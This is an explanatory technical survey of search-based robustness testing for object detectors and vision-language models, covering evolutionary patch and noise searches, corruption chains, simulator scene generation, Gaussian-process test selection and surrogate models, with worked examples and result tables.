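4. The algorithm pools parents and children and sorts all 80 into fronts. Patches that no other patch dominates get rank 1. It sets these aside, gives rank 2 to those that no remaining patch dominates, and continues until every patch has a rank.
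5. It fills the next population from the best ranks downwards. When a front no longer fits as a whole, it keeps the patches with the largest crowding distance, a measure of how far apart a patch's neighbours are.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has completed 500 generations.

This example sorts six invented patches using only the mean confidence and the size score *f*₃, to keep it short. Both should be low.

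| Patch | Mean confidence | *f*₃ | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.002 | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.004 | 1 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.005 | 1 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.012 | 1 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.006 | 2 |
| F | 0.85 | 0.010 | 3 |

Patch B dominates E because it lowers the confidence further with a smaller change, and E dominates F. Patches A to D don't dominate one another, because each lowers the confidence further than the one before it but is also larger.

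Suppose the next population has room for only three patches. A and D stay, because the algorithm always keeps the two ends of a front. To choose between B and C, it takes the gap between each patch's two neighbours on each objective, divides it by the front's full range on that objective, and adds the results. It keeps the patch with the larger sum. For B, whose neighbours are A and C, the sum is (0.90 − 0.55)/0.50 + (0.005 − 0.002)/0.010 = 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00. For C it is 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20, so C stays.

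Patch A survives although it hardly affects the detector, because it is the faintest patch and no other patch can dominate it. A finished run of NSGA-II will therefore normally contain patches that cause no failure, which affects how to interpret PROBE's results.

### What PROBE found on three screw detectors

Isaku and colleagues tested three YOLOv11 detectors. The first was trained only on images of black screws. The second's training data also included objects that are not screws, and the third's added the fixtures that hold screws. They used 802 photographs in total and ran PROBE ten times on each, with 20,000 evaluations per run. Random search had the same bounds and number of evaluations.

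| Detector | Photographs | Failure rate, PROBE | Failure rate, random search | *f*₃ of failing patches, PROBE | *f*₃ of failing patches, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws | 331 | 26.3% | 9.9% | 0.0112 | 0.0152 |
| Non-screws added | 400 | 23.3% | 6.4% | 0.0135 | 0.0218 |
| Fixtures added | 71 | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0039 | 0.0152 |

PROBE found more failures than random search on every detector tested, and with smaller changes. These results don't show whether guided search has this advantage in general.

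The percentages are shares of the patches that the search returned at the end, 40 per photograph and run. For the black-screw detector, 34,880 of the 132,400 returned patches, about a quarter, caused a failure. PROBE tried about 66 million patches to arrive at those 132,400, and the share of failures among all the patches it tried could be much lower or higher. The failure rate among returned patches also depends on how many faint, harmless patches NSGA-II keeps. It is useful for comparing two searches that return equally many patches, or two detectors under the same search, but it doesn't estimate how often a detector will fail in use.

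A second reason for caution is that all 802 photographs come from the detectors' training data. Isaku and colleagues also used 25 unseen photographs to study whether patches carry over between detectors. On these, the failure rates for patches tested on the detector they were found on were 42.9%, 37.3% and 15.2%, all higher than on the training photographs. These figures are rough because there were only 25 photographs. Some of the increase may also have little to do with the patches, because a detector can get an unfamiliar photograph wrong without one.

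The patches mostly changed an object's label and seldom made the object disappear from the output. For the black-screw detector, the 40 patches from one run on one photograph caused on average about 7.2 misclassifications, 2.0 ambiguous results, and less than one each of missed and mislocalised detections. The second detector was similar, with 5.7 misclassifications and 2.6 ambiguous results. A robot that acts on a wrong label might leave a screw in place or try to unscrew something that isn't a screw.

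The detector with fixtures in its training data mostly drew boxes in the wrong place (2.7 per photograph, against 1.8 misclassifications). It failed least often although it had the fewest training images, 419 against 989 and 1,189 for the other two. Its developers also used more kinds of augmentation, adding crops and rotations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fixtures or the augmentation made it more robust.

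Even patches that caused no failure could move the predicted box. Isaku and colleagues give the example of a screw detection whose IoU falls from 0.92 to 0.78, which still counts as correct but may be enough to spoil the robot's work. These patches changed the IoU by more than 0.05 in 10.5% of cases for the black-screw detector and 17.5% for the second detector, but only 0.02% for the third.

### Patches that carry over to another detector

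A patch that breaks one detector may also break another. If it does, a tester can keep the patches from one version of the software and try them on the next without repeating the search. The 25 unseen photographs gave these failure rates for PROBE's patches:

| Search ran on | Tested on black-screw detector | Tested on non-screw detector | Tested on fixture detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-screw detector | 42.9% | 16.6% | 0.8% |
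| Non-screw detector | 29.8% | 37.3% | 2.4% |
| Fixture detector | 18.4% | 8.3% | 15.2% |

Patches from random search also carried over, but less often in every pairing. Patches the search found on the fixture detector broke the black-screw detector more often than the fixture detector itself, but almost none carried over in the other direction.

Reusing patches found for one detector can understate how often another fails. The black-screw detector's patches produced a failure rate of only 0.8% on the fixture detector, while a fresh search produced a rate of 15.2%. Isaku and colleagues therefore recommend reused patches as a starting point, but warn that a new version that passes them is not necessarily robust.

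### Noise on single pixels

PROBE can produce only round patches. Other tests let the search change individual pixels, which gives it far more possible changes to explore and often produces noise that people barely notice. *Evoattack* (Chan and Cheng, 2025) describes a genetic algorithm that tests how well detectors withstand such noise. The algorithm searches for noise that suppresses every detection in a photograph. It adds slight noise inside the boxes that the detector reports and favours images on which the detector's confidence is lower. It changes only a few pixels per object at first and gradually changes more, to avoid adding unnecessary noise to photographs on which the detector is already close to failing.

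Chan and Cheng applied EvoAttack to the detectors RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, using images from both road vehicles and aircraft. In early experiments on 30 photographs, EvoAttack removed all detections from RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, but it had to change nearly twice as many pixels on average for Faster R-CNN. When a search succeeds on every photograph, detectors can still be compared by the amount of noise needed, though not by the success rate.

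TM-EVO extends EvoAttack to find failures with less noise. Apart from its weighted fitness function, its main addition is a clean-up step that restores some of the changed pixels to their original values after each mutation. TM-EVO keeps the cleaner image only if the detector's confidence stays the same.

McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues compared TM-EVO with EvoAttack on ten photographs, five of everyday scenes and five of streets. They tested Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer-based detector, and repeated each run five times. Both programs caused a failure every time. TM-EVO changed 60.8% fewer pixels on average, but it did not consistently reduce the total size of the change, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. Compared with EvoAttack, the total change was 30.9% smaller for Faster R-CNN, but for DETR it was about the same on everyday scenes and 10.2%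 larger on street scenes. Changing fewer pixels can therefore mean changing each of them more. Neither program was consistently faster, and ten photographs are too few to say much about either detector in general.

### Changes in one place, errors in another

EvoAttack, TM-EVO and PROBE place their changes on or near the objects. Doan and colleagues instead looked for a "butterfly effect", in which noise in one part of a picture alters detections elsewhere. They also used NSGA-II, with three objectives: make the noise weak, reduce the overlap between the old and new boxes, and keep the noise far from every object the detector originally found.

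The main experiment used 25 copies of YOLOv5 and 25 of DETR, each trained from a different random starting point. Each copy was tested on 16 street photographs with noise only in the right half. Training many copies reduces the chance that a result comes from one unusual network.

Weaker noise caused larger errors in DETR than in YOLOv5. In one photograph, barely visible noise on the right shrank DETR's box around a car on the left, while YOLOv5's boxes stayed almost the same under noise that a person could easily see. Doan and colleagues had expected such a difference because DETR is a transformer, and its attention mechanism directly connects any two regions of an image. In another example, however, noise in one half of the image made YOLOv5 miss bicycles in the other. The study does not report how often the noise makes objects disappear or false ones appear.

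| Test | What it varies | What the search aims for | Missed detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | One patch of colour on or near the objects | Low confidence and IoU, small and faint patch | Some, but fewer than wrong labels | Finds wrong labels and conflicting boxes, but has no objective for boxes on empty background |
| EvoAttack | Noise inside detected boxes | Low confidence | Its target | Does not look for them |
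| TM-EVO | Noise inside detected boxes, with a clean-up step | Low confidence, few changed pixels, small total change | Its target | Does not look for them |
| Butterfly effect study | Noise in one half of the picture | Low overlap with the original boxes, weak noise far from objects | Found in the untouched half | Found in the untouched half, without an objective for them |

The last column has the most gaps, although false detections may be easier to provoke than missed ones. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) tests detectors by changing the pixels a detection depends on. With limits on how much the image could change, the test made YOLO add a detection in up to 53% of cases and removed all detections in just over 30%. Faster R-CNN was the detector most prone to adding boxes. The search by Liang and colleagues is closer to what a tester would need to fill the column because it rewards false boxes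 directly.

### Chains of rain, fog, blur and noise

Cameras also encounter rain, fog, motion blur and poor light, and testers have long simulated these conditions when evaluating detectors. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) traces fixed sets of these simulated corruptions back to 2019, when one research group published a general set and another published one for object detection in driving. These sets usually apply one corruption at a time, but a search can look for combinations that harm detection more than each corruption does alone.

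In *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024) searched for image corruptions that degrade a segmentation model at Siemens. The model finds railway tracks in pictures taken from the front of a train. The search selects six of twelve corruptions, puts them in order and sets their strengths. The rain effect alone has six settings, including the density, angle and speed of the drops. The search uses differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm, to lower the model's mean IoU as far as possible.

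Without limits, the search could turn the contrast down to zero. Otte and colleagues therefore tested each setting separately on the whole dataset and capped it at the value that lowered the mean IoU by about 1%. They also sorted the 8,500 pictures into 30 groups of similar scenes and searched for one chain per group. A chain that worsens detection in hundreds of similar pictures is more informative than one that does so in a single picture. Finding one is slow, since the search took about 20 hours on a graphics processor for a group of 300 pictures.

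The mean IoU fell by 0.65 for pictures taken at night or in tunnels, by 0.42 in city streets and by only 0.08 for yellow fields. Otte and colleagues conclude that the model is less robust on dark pictures, in complex urban scenes and when a windscreen wiper is in view. The evidence on wipers is mixed, because the drop with a wiper in view was 0.44 for snow and 0.46 for brown soil but only 0.08 for grass. Blur appeared in every chain, usually near the start, while fog appeared in only three.

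The combination may not explain the whole difference between the drop of 0.65 and the 1% limit. The limit applies to each setting, so an effect with six settings can cause a drop of more than 1% on its own. The limit is also an average over all pictures, and night pictures may suffer far more than average from the same loss of contrast. Even so, the differences between groups suggest what kinds of scene deserve more testing, which a single average would not do.

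*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) keeps the changes reasonable in a different way, by making resemblance to the original an objective of the search. It tests an image classifier, which gives each picture one label. Four corruptions (speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation) with six levels each, including "off", make 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. NSGA-II searches for combinations that lower the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 pictures as much as possible while changing the pictures as little as possible.

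Because the space is small, Arif and colleagues could also test all 1,296 combinations and identify the true Pareto front. It contained 27 combinations. They then measured how early each method found them, using a score on which random order comes out at about 0.5 and higher is better. With a measure of resemblance called SSIM, which compares the structure of each changed picture with its original, the results were:

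| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| TESTNAV (NSGA-II with two objectives) | 0.704 |
| Greedy search with a single score | 0.557 |
| Genetic algorithm with a single score | 0.540 |
| Random search | 0.510 |

On some language and code tasks, though, the genetic algorithm with a single score did better than TESTNAV. Where TESTNAV found the complete front, it had tested between 35.8% and 89.3% of the combinations, so its saving over exhaustive testing varied widely.

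A version of the search that optimized only for damage scored between 0.185 and 0.384 across the tasks, worse than random search. It focused on heavily degraded inputs and neglected milder combinations that still caused errors. Two-thirds of the 27 combinations on the front involve more than one corruption, so tests that apply one corruption at a time would miss most of them.

*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses NSGA-II to search chains of geometric transformations, testing models that give text answers about underwater images. It also justifies searching on the grounds that trying every chain with every setting would take too much computation.

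### Would such changes ever occur?

Critics can object that a search finds changes no camera will record. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time* (2021) says it is unclear whether noise on single pixels matters outside a true worst case, and whether a model that withstands such noise also withstands realistic distortions. Using simulated weather instead doesn't settle the objection, since *COCO-O* (2023), a collection of test images for object detectors, notes that it remains unclear whether synthetic corruptions approximate real scenes.

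Otte and colleagues agree that a camera is unlikely to encounter pixel noise, and give this as their reason for using only common corruptions. But corruptions that may be common individually can still form an uncommon combination. For pictures of snow with a wiper in view, their search selected blur, noise, a geometric distortion, zoom, rain and padding, in that order. Rain over a snowy scene is unusual, and padding adds a border unrelated to the weather.

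Isaku and colleagues argue that small, local changes are more likely in practice than strong ones because they resemble variations in lighting or surface wear. This argument is reasonable for the size of the changes but harder to defend for their shape and colour. Glare from a lamp follows the shape of the metal and usually brightens red, green and blue together, whereas PROBE may add blue and remove red in a perfect circle. The experiment doesn't link any particular patch to a particular lamp or scratch. A tester could look for such a link by photographing the same laptop under tinted or uneven light and checking whether the detector makes the same mistake.

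*TESTNAV* argues that real corruptions rarely occur alone and that failures on inputs close to the original are the most informative. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), whose tests include a YOLOv11 detector on street images, adds that strong combinations of corruptions are not necessarily invalid, since weather and sensor effects often occur together. It leaves the choice of corruptions and their levels to experts who know where the system will operate.

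They also show that an automatic measure of realism can be unreliable. Their measure, KID, compares features of the changed pictures with those of the originals. In one comparison, a mixture of four corruptions scored better than a mixture of three with the same total severity, which matched how the pictures looked. In others, two pictures had the same score although a person could recognise the object in only one of them. A deeper difficulty is that a picture's resemblance to the original doesn't show how likely it is to occur. Thick fog occurs every winter even though it transforms a street scene, while a faint greenish disc on a screw may never occur, despite leaving the photograph almost unchanged.

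Some conclusions don't depend on how likely the change is. Doan and colleagues infer from the butterfly effect that training with random noise over the whole image is not enough to make a detector robust. This would hold even if no camera produced their noise. In ISO's terms, the search would then have exposed an insufficiency without identifying a realistic triggering condition. Developers can still address the insufficiency, for example by adding the failing images to the training data, as both Isaku and colleagues and Otte and colleagues suggest.

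## Searching over the contents of a simulated scene

Adding noise or a patch of colour to a photograph does not change where the people and cars are. To find out whether a detector misses a cyclist half hidden by a van at dusk, a tester needs an image of that situation, which the labelled photographs may not include. A simulator can produce one from a description of the scene. The search varies this description, and the simulator draws a new image for each candidate.

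### From a list of numbers to a labelled image

A vector describes the scene, and each entry sets one property, such as an object's position, a person's pose, a car's colour, the strength of the light or the height of the camera. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), which tests the detection of stop signs, describes the weather with five numbers: cloudiness, precipitation, fog density and two angles for the sun. Other entries add objects that partly hide the sign.

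One of the earliest encodings for detectors has only three numbers. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, pasted a picture of a car onto a photograph of a road. The numbers, each between 0 and 1, set the car's sideways position, its distance and the contrast of the image. Raising them from 0 to 1 moves the car from left to right, moves it away from the camera and lowers the contrast. The program shrinks the car as it moves towards the vanishing point, where the edges of the road appear to meet, to keep the perspective right.

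A year later, the same group extended the vector to 14 entries in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018). Four entries choose the background and up to three cars from a library of 35 roads and 36 car models, six place the cars, and four set brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Newer tools render the scene from three-dimensional models, so the search can also rotate objects and move lamps.

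The entries have different units, so testers often rescale them. Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, keep every entry *N* between −1 and 1 and convert it with

value = (*N* + 1) × (maximum − minimum) / 2 + minimum.

If the time of day can range from 7:00 to 17:00, an entry of 0.5 becomes 1.5 × 10/2 + 7 = 14.5, or 14:30. The algorithm can then mutate hours and metres in the same way. Categories such as vehicle type are harder to handle because, unlike fog densities, they have no values in between. A small step in such an entry may replace a hatchback with a lorry and change the picture completely.

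Some vectors describe impossible scenes, such as two boxes in the same place, and the program has to reject or repair them. An object can also be unrecognisable because its three-dimensional model is poor. *MAPS* (2026), a synthetic dataset for testing image classifiers, checks each object with an evolutionary algorithm that searches over nine scene parameters for at least one setting in which a classifier recognises it. Without such a check, a tester might attribute a failure to fog when the object's model would cause it in any weather.

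The simulator supplies the labels along with the image, but they can be wrong. The usual method in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, takes the coordinates of every object on the map and converts them to the camera's point of view. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl, 2025) reports that this method produces "ghost boxes", which mark places where there is nothing to detect, and describes a way to filter them out. If a ghost box stays in the labels, the oracle wrongly records a missed detection. Testers can instead have the simulator render each object in its own colour and draw the box around the object's visible pixels.

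### Spreading tests evenly

Before looking for the worst scene, a tester may want an overview of the space. Uniform random points tend to form clusters and leave gaps. A low-discrepancy sequence fills the space more evenly. For a set of *m* points and a box-shaped region *J* in a space of volume 1, the discrepancy is

*D*(*J*) = | (number of points in *J*) / *m* − volume of *J* |.

If a region takes up a tenth of the space but contains 130 of the 1,000 points, its discrepancy is 0.03. The construction is designed to keep the largest discrepancy over all regions small.

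Dreossi and colleagues used two such constructions in 2017, a lattice, which steps through the space at regular intervals, and the Halton sequence. To get the *n*th Halton value, one writes *n* in some base, reverses its digits and puts them after the point. In base 2, the number 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. The sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, and each new value falls in a gap left by earlier ones. Each entry of the scene vector uses a different prime base. With bases 2 and 3, the first three points are (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3) and (3/4, 1/9).

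In one experiment, two detectors were run on 1,000 images, generated by Halton sampling, of a Honda Civic on a country road. SqueezeDet, a network designed for driving, was mostly confident and accurate but had a blind spot for cars on the right at middle distance. YOLO's confidence and IoU fell with distance, and it had a blind spot on the far left. Plotting the scores by the car's position on the road makes such regions visible at once, which a list of the worst failures would not. Because the images showed only one car and one background, the blind spots may be due to this particular car and background as much as to the detectors.

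Covering the space evenly takes many more points as the vector gets longer. A grid with ten values per axis has 1,000 points in three dimensions, while a grid with only two values per axis has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 points in 14 dimensions.

### A Gaussian process that picks the next scene

Dreossi and colleagues therefore also proposed a search that learns from earlier tests. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested scene and gives a standard deviation to measure the prediction's uncertainty. The tester looks for scenes where the score, such as the detector's confidence in a real car, is low.

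With one earlier test and no noise, the prediction is simple enough to do by hand:

mean = *m* + *ρ*(*y* − *m*)

standard deviation = *s*√(1 − *ρ*²)

Here *m* and *s* are the average and the spread of the scores expected before any test, *y* is the score of the tested scene, and *ρ* is the correlation assumed between the two scenes. A function called the kernel sets *ρ*, usually close to 1 for similar scenes and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose *m* is 0.6, *s* is 0.2 and the tested scene scored 0.9. For a similar scene with *ρ* = 0.9, the predicted score is 0.87 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. For a very different scene with *ρ* = 0.1, it is 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.20, almost the same as before the test. With many earlier tests the formulas use matrices, but predictions are still more certain for scenes similar to a tested one.

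The search then tests the scene with the smallest lower confidence bound,

LCB = mean − *κ* × standard deviation,

where *κ* sets how much weight uncertainty gets. (The 2017 paper writes *κ* as the square root of a constant *β*.) Take *κ* = 2 and two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | LCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.7 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |

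The search tests B, although A has the lower predicted score, because A's score is nearly certain and the detector could plausibly do much worse on B. With *κ* = 0, the search would choose A and might never leave a region where scores are already well predicted. If B scores 0.85 when tested, the uncertainty around it shrinks and the search may test A next.

Choosing every test this way takes extra computation, so the method makes most sense when a single test is slow. It also depends on the kernel, because a model built for smooth changes will predict badly when the detector's confidence drops suddenly, as it might when a lamp post covers a cyclist's head. The 2017 paper's blind spots came from the Halton images, and it reports no results for the Gaussian process, so we don't know how well the method worked on SqueezeDet and YOLO. Testers still use the approach, mostly on driving functions.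 *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) applies it to a motion planner, the software that chooses a car's path.

In the 2018 study, Dreossi and colleagues compared a simpler kind of guided search with Halton and uniform random sampling. They tabulated SqueezeDet's failures, identified the cars and backgrounds that occurred most often in them, and restricted sampling to those parts of the space. An image counted as a failure if precision or recall on it was below 0.75. In 10,000 tries, the restricted search found 329 failures, Halton sampling found 287 and uniform random sampling found 103.

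The Halton figure is hard to explain. Random points land in a failing region in proportion to its size, and evenly spread points should do the same with less variation, so even coverage alone should not nearly triple the number of failures found. The study also reports that finding one failure took an average of 30 seconds with uniform sampling and 92 with Halton sampling. These results can both be right only if each Halton try took more than eight times as long as a uniform one. The restricted search's advantage over uniform sampling is easier to accept, because it concentrated on scenes already known to be difficult.

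The group also measured progress by how long it took to find failures after repeated retraining. They added failures to the training data, retrained the detector and searched again with uniform sampling. The first round of failures took about 6 hours to find, the second 14 and the third 26. They stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours.

### Robot arms in a photorealistic simulator

*In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk and Reid, 2024) presents MARTENS, a framework that combines a genetic algorithm with Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's photorealistic robot simulator. MARTENS tests robot arms that take cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt and stack them on a pallet. One arm has a suction gripper and the other a parallel gripper, which closes around the box. A YOLOv8 detector estimates the position and rotation of each box from the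 images of a fixed camera above the belt.

A test scene has three boxes and one lamp:

(*x*₁, *y*₁, *r*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, *r*₂, *x*₃, *y*₃, *r*₃, *l*)

Each box has two coordinates and a rotation between −30 and 30 degrees, and *l* is the brightness. Boxes may not overlap or leave the camera's view. The search maximises

*F* = (0.5 / 0.01) × largest position error + (0.5 / 1) × largest rotation error.

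With position measured in metres and rotation in degrees, a position error of 1 cm adds as much to the score as a rotation error of 1 degree. Because the score uses the largest errors instead of the averages, one badly placed box is enough to give a scene a high score.

*F* measures the detector's error, but the oracle watches the robot. A test fails if the arm leaves a box more than 5 degrees askew or more than half its size away from the target. Each test took about five minutes, so a run of 220 tests lasted more than 17 hours. Five runs per method gave these totals:

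| Result | Suction, genetic | Suction, random | Parallel, genetic | Parallel, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1,082 | 1,093 | 1,084 | 1,100 |
| Failures | 794 | 532 | 34 | 27 |
| Failures with an inaccurate detection | 782 | 510 | 12 | 9 |
| Failures despite an acceptable detection | 12 | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Successes despite an inaccurate detection | 45 | 26 | 112 | 33 |

The genetic algorithm found 49% more failures than random generation on the first robot and 26% more on the second, which the study summarises as 25 to 50%. The second gain is seven extra failures in about 1,100 tests and could be chance. The search had a clearer effect on that robot's harmless inaccurate detections, finding over three times as many as random generation did (last row). The fitness function rewards inaccurate detections whether or not the robot drops the box.

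Even with random scenes, the first robot failed in almost half of all tests. One possible reason is that its detector's training images contained rotations only from −25 to 25 degrees. If the rotations in a test scene are uniform between −30 and 30 degrees, at least one of three boxes will lie outside the training range with probability 1 − (50/60)³, or 42%. This gap can't be the whole explanation, since the second detector had it too and seldom failed, but a tester should rule out such a mismatch before looking for subtler causes.

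Humeniuk and Reid then fine-tuned each detector on images from failed tests and from successful tests with inaccurate detections, and ran the same scenes again. After training on the genetic algorithm's images, 838 of 839 scenes passed on the first robot and 145 of 147 on the second. The detectors had just trained on these scenes, so the result shows that they learned them but is little evidence of how they would perform on new ones. The remaining failures had other causes. An arm shook before setting down its box, and the parallel gripper could not reach between boxes placed close together.

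Tests on about 100 photographs of each real installation give a better idea of the benefit. With no real images in the training data, mean average precision rose from 0.911 before the repair to 0.915 after it on the first installation, and from 0.723 to 0.822 on the second. The engineers attributed the second installation's lower scores partly to the camera's fisheye distortion, which the simulator did not reproduce.

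After further training with some of the real photographs, the repaired detectors reached 0.948 and 0.892. Detectors trained on synthetic images but not repaired reached 0.936 and 0.871, and detectors trained only on the real photographs reached 0.806 and 0.755. Most of the improvement therefore came from the synthetic images in general, and the failures found by the search added only about 0.01 to 0.02. With only about 20 photographs in each final test set, a difference that small is uncertain.

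### Scenes inside a car

The same kind of search works when the system under test produces text. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) presents ISU-Test, which tests models that describe the inside of a car from a single image. A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and responds in text, in this case with answers about subjects such as the driver, a child seat or luggage.

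The scene vector sets the driver's gender, expression, height, weight, shirt and seat belt, the position of a phone, the presence and direction of a child seat, the luggage and the lighting. For question answering, the score is the weighted share of correct answers. Eight safety-related features count 0.10 each, and four others, such as a cola can, count 0.05 each. A model that gets the driver's gender and the direction of the child seat wrong scores 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. A genetic algorithm minimises this score and, as a second objective, tries to make new scenes differ from earlier ones.

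Sorokin and Friedl compared ISU-Test with random scenes on three general models from 2025 and two BMW prototypes, ISU and ISU-Flash. The figures are percentages of the tested scenes.

| System | Any wrong answer, ISU-Test | Any wrong answer, random | Score of 0.8 or less, ISU-Test | Score of 0.8 or less, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2 | 71.7 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0 | 38.2 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
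| MoonDream2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ISU | 66.5 | 37.2 | 20.8 | 5.7 |
| ISU-Flash | 61.7 | 30.0 | 14.2 | 2.3 |

ISU-Test's advantage over random scenes depends on how serious a failure has to be. If one wrong answer is enough, random scenes produce many failures, and ISU-Test at most doubles the rate. If a failure requires a score of 0.8 or less, which takes at least two mistakes on safety-related features or a larger mix of mistakes, ISU-Test finds up to ten times as many. MoonDream2, a small model, failed so often that guidance had no room to increase the rate.

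To measure variety, they grouped the failing images by visual similarity and counted how many groups each method reached. For question answering, both methods covered between 95% and 100% of the groups on every system. For captioning, ISU-Test covered 86% of the groups for Gemini-2.5-Flash, while random testing covered 24%. Some of that difference comes from the number of failures each method found, since a method that finds few failures can't reach many groups.

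Sorokin and Friedl also rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car, with three volunteers and a baby doll. For 89% of the features compared, ISU-Flash was either right on both the simulated and real images or wrong on both. This is encouraging, but the figure includes features that the system got right both times, so it doesn't measure how many of the simulated failures also occurred in the real car. Disagreements were most common for luggage behind the seats and for a black belt across a black shirt. Other work tries to reduce such disagreements by using generative models to make simulator images more realistic.

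### One image or the whole drive

A test on single images counts every miss as a failure, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima caution that missing an object in one frame may do no harm. Most driving systems have a tracker, which keeps a record of objects from one frame to the next. In a case described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. The tracker drops the stopped car only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and a crash occurs only after five more misses.

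Misses on successive frames are seldom independent, because a cause such as an unusual paint colour is still present in the next frame. If they were independent, a detector that missed the car in 20% of frames would miss it 14 times in a row with a probability of 0.2¹⁴, about one in six billion. For a detector that feeds a tracker, the longest run of misses would be a more useful fitness value than the confidence on one frame.

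*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for testing the complete system, from the same Berkeley group as the pasted-car work. The tester describes scenes in Scenic, a language for specifying relations between objects, such as a car five to eight metres behind another, and writes a rule for the whole drive. The search scores each simulated drive by how close it comes to breaking that rule.

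In one example, a broken-down car and some traffic cones block the road. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the test vehicle changes lane when the estimate falls below 15 metres. The rule requires the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to swerve too far. The search could vary the positions and directions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the test vehicle. It found a scene in which the network missed the cones because the broken-down car behind them was orange. The test vehicle changed lane too late and hit the car.

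The score measured only the drive, but the search still uncovered a detector error that clearly mattered. In ISO's terms, the orange car is a potential triggering condition. Dreossi and colleagues show only one such scene and give no failure rate for orange cars. A tester could confirm the cause by changing only the car's color.

Tests of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, found similar chains of events. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports eight collisions with obstacles when Apollo ran with its own perception switched on. In one, Apollo never detected a deer at a junction. It did not crash when a pedestrian of ordinary height replaced the deer. In another collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian only intermittently until about half a second before impact, too late for braking to help.

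A collision in a simulator does not prove that the detector failed. Ebadi and colleagues tested how Apollo reacted to a crossing pedestrian in the SVL simulator. Their genetic algorithm rewarded collisions, closeness to other road users and long journeys. With 200 simulations of about ten seconds each, it caused twice as many collisions as random testing. But the simulator gave Apollo the true positions of all objects, so the study did not test a detector, although its title mentions "pedestrian detection". The search varied rain, fog and the colour of clothing, but none of these could hide the pedestrian from Apollo, which received her coordinates directly. Many of the collisions also did not recur when Ebadi and colleagues reran the same scenario, mainly because Apollo's behaviour varies between runs.

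When a test includes perception, the tester still has to find out which component caused a failure. *MoDitector* (2025) uses separate oracles for perception, prediction, planning and control, so that a collision caused by an unsafe choice of path is not attributed to the detector.

A middle way is to keep testing single images but weight each missed object by how dangerous the miss could be. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that takes account of an object's speed, direction, distance and size, and of the damage a collision could do. Used as a fitness function, this score would steer a search towards missed people close to the road and away from missed parked cars on the horizon. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 40 studies of camera perception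 and 37 of complete driving systems, so research is split fairly evenly between the two levels.

### Replacing slow simulations with predictions

A whole drive takes much longer to simulate than one image. *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2016) studies a camera system that warns drivers of pedestrians. Each simulation took about two minutes, so a search limited to two and a half hours can run only about 75 simulations.

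The scene vector has five entries: the car's speed, two coordinates for the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's direction and speed. Light and weather had to stay fixed during a search because the engineers could change them only by hand. NSGA-II minimised the distance between the car and the pedestrian, the distance between the pedestrian and the zone that should set off the most urgent warning, and the time to collision. These objectives measure how dangerous the situation is and don't include the detector's output. The search therefore finds scenes in which missing the pedestrian would matter, and the simulation shows whether the detector does miss them.

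To run fewer simulations, the team trained a surrogate model for each objective, a small neural network that predicts the objective's value from the five entries and gives an error margin. Suppose the ten best scenes so far all bring the car within 4 metres of the pedestrian, and the surrogate predicts 9 metres for a new scene, give or take 3. Even at the low end of that range, the car would be 6 metres away, so the search discards the scene without simulating it. If the margin were 6 metres, the distance could be as low as 3, and the search would have to simulate the scene. The actual method applies this reasoning to all three objectives at once, and it simulates every scene it finally keeps.

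The surrogates reduced the simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9. Over 40 runs, NSGA-II with surrogates did better on average than plain NSGA-II, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its worst run was much better than the worst run without surrogates, which matters to a tester who has time for only one run. Its advantage over random search was statistically significant from 30 minutes onwards.

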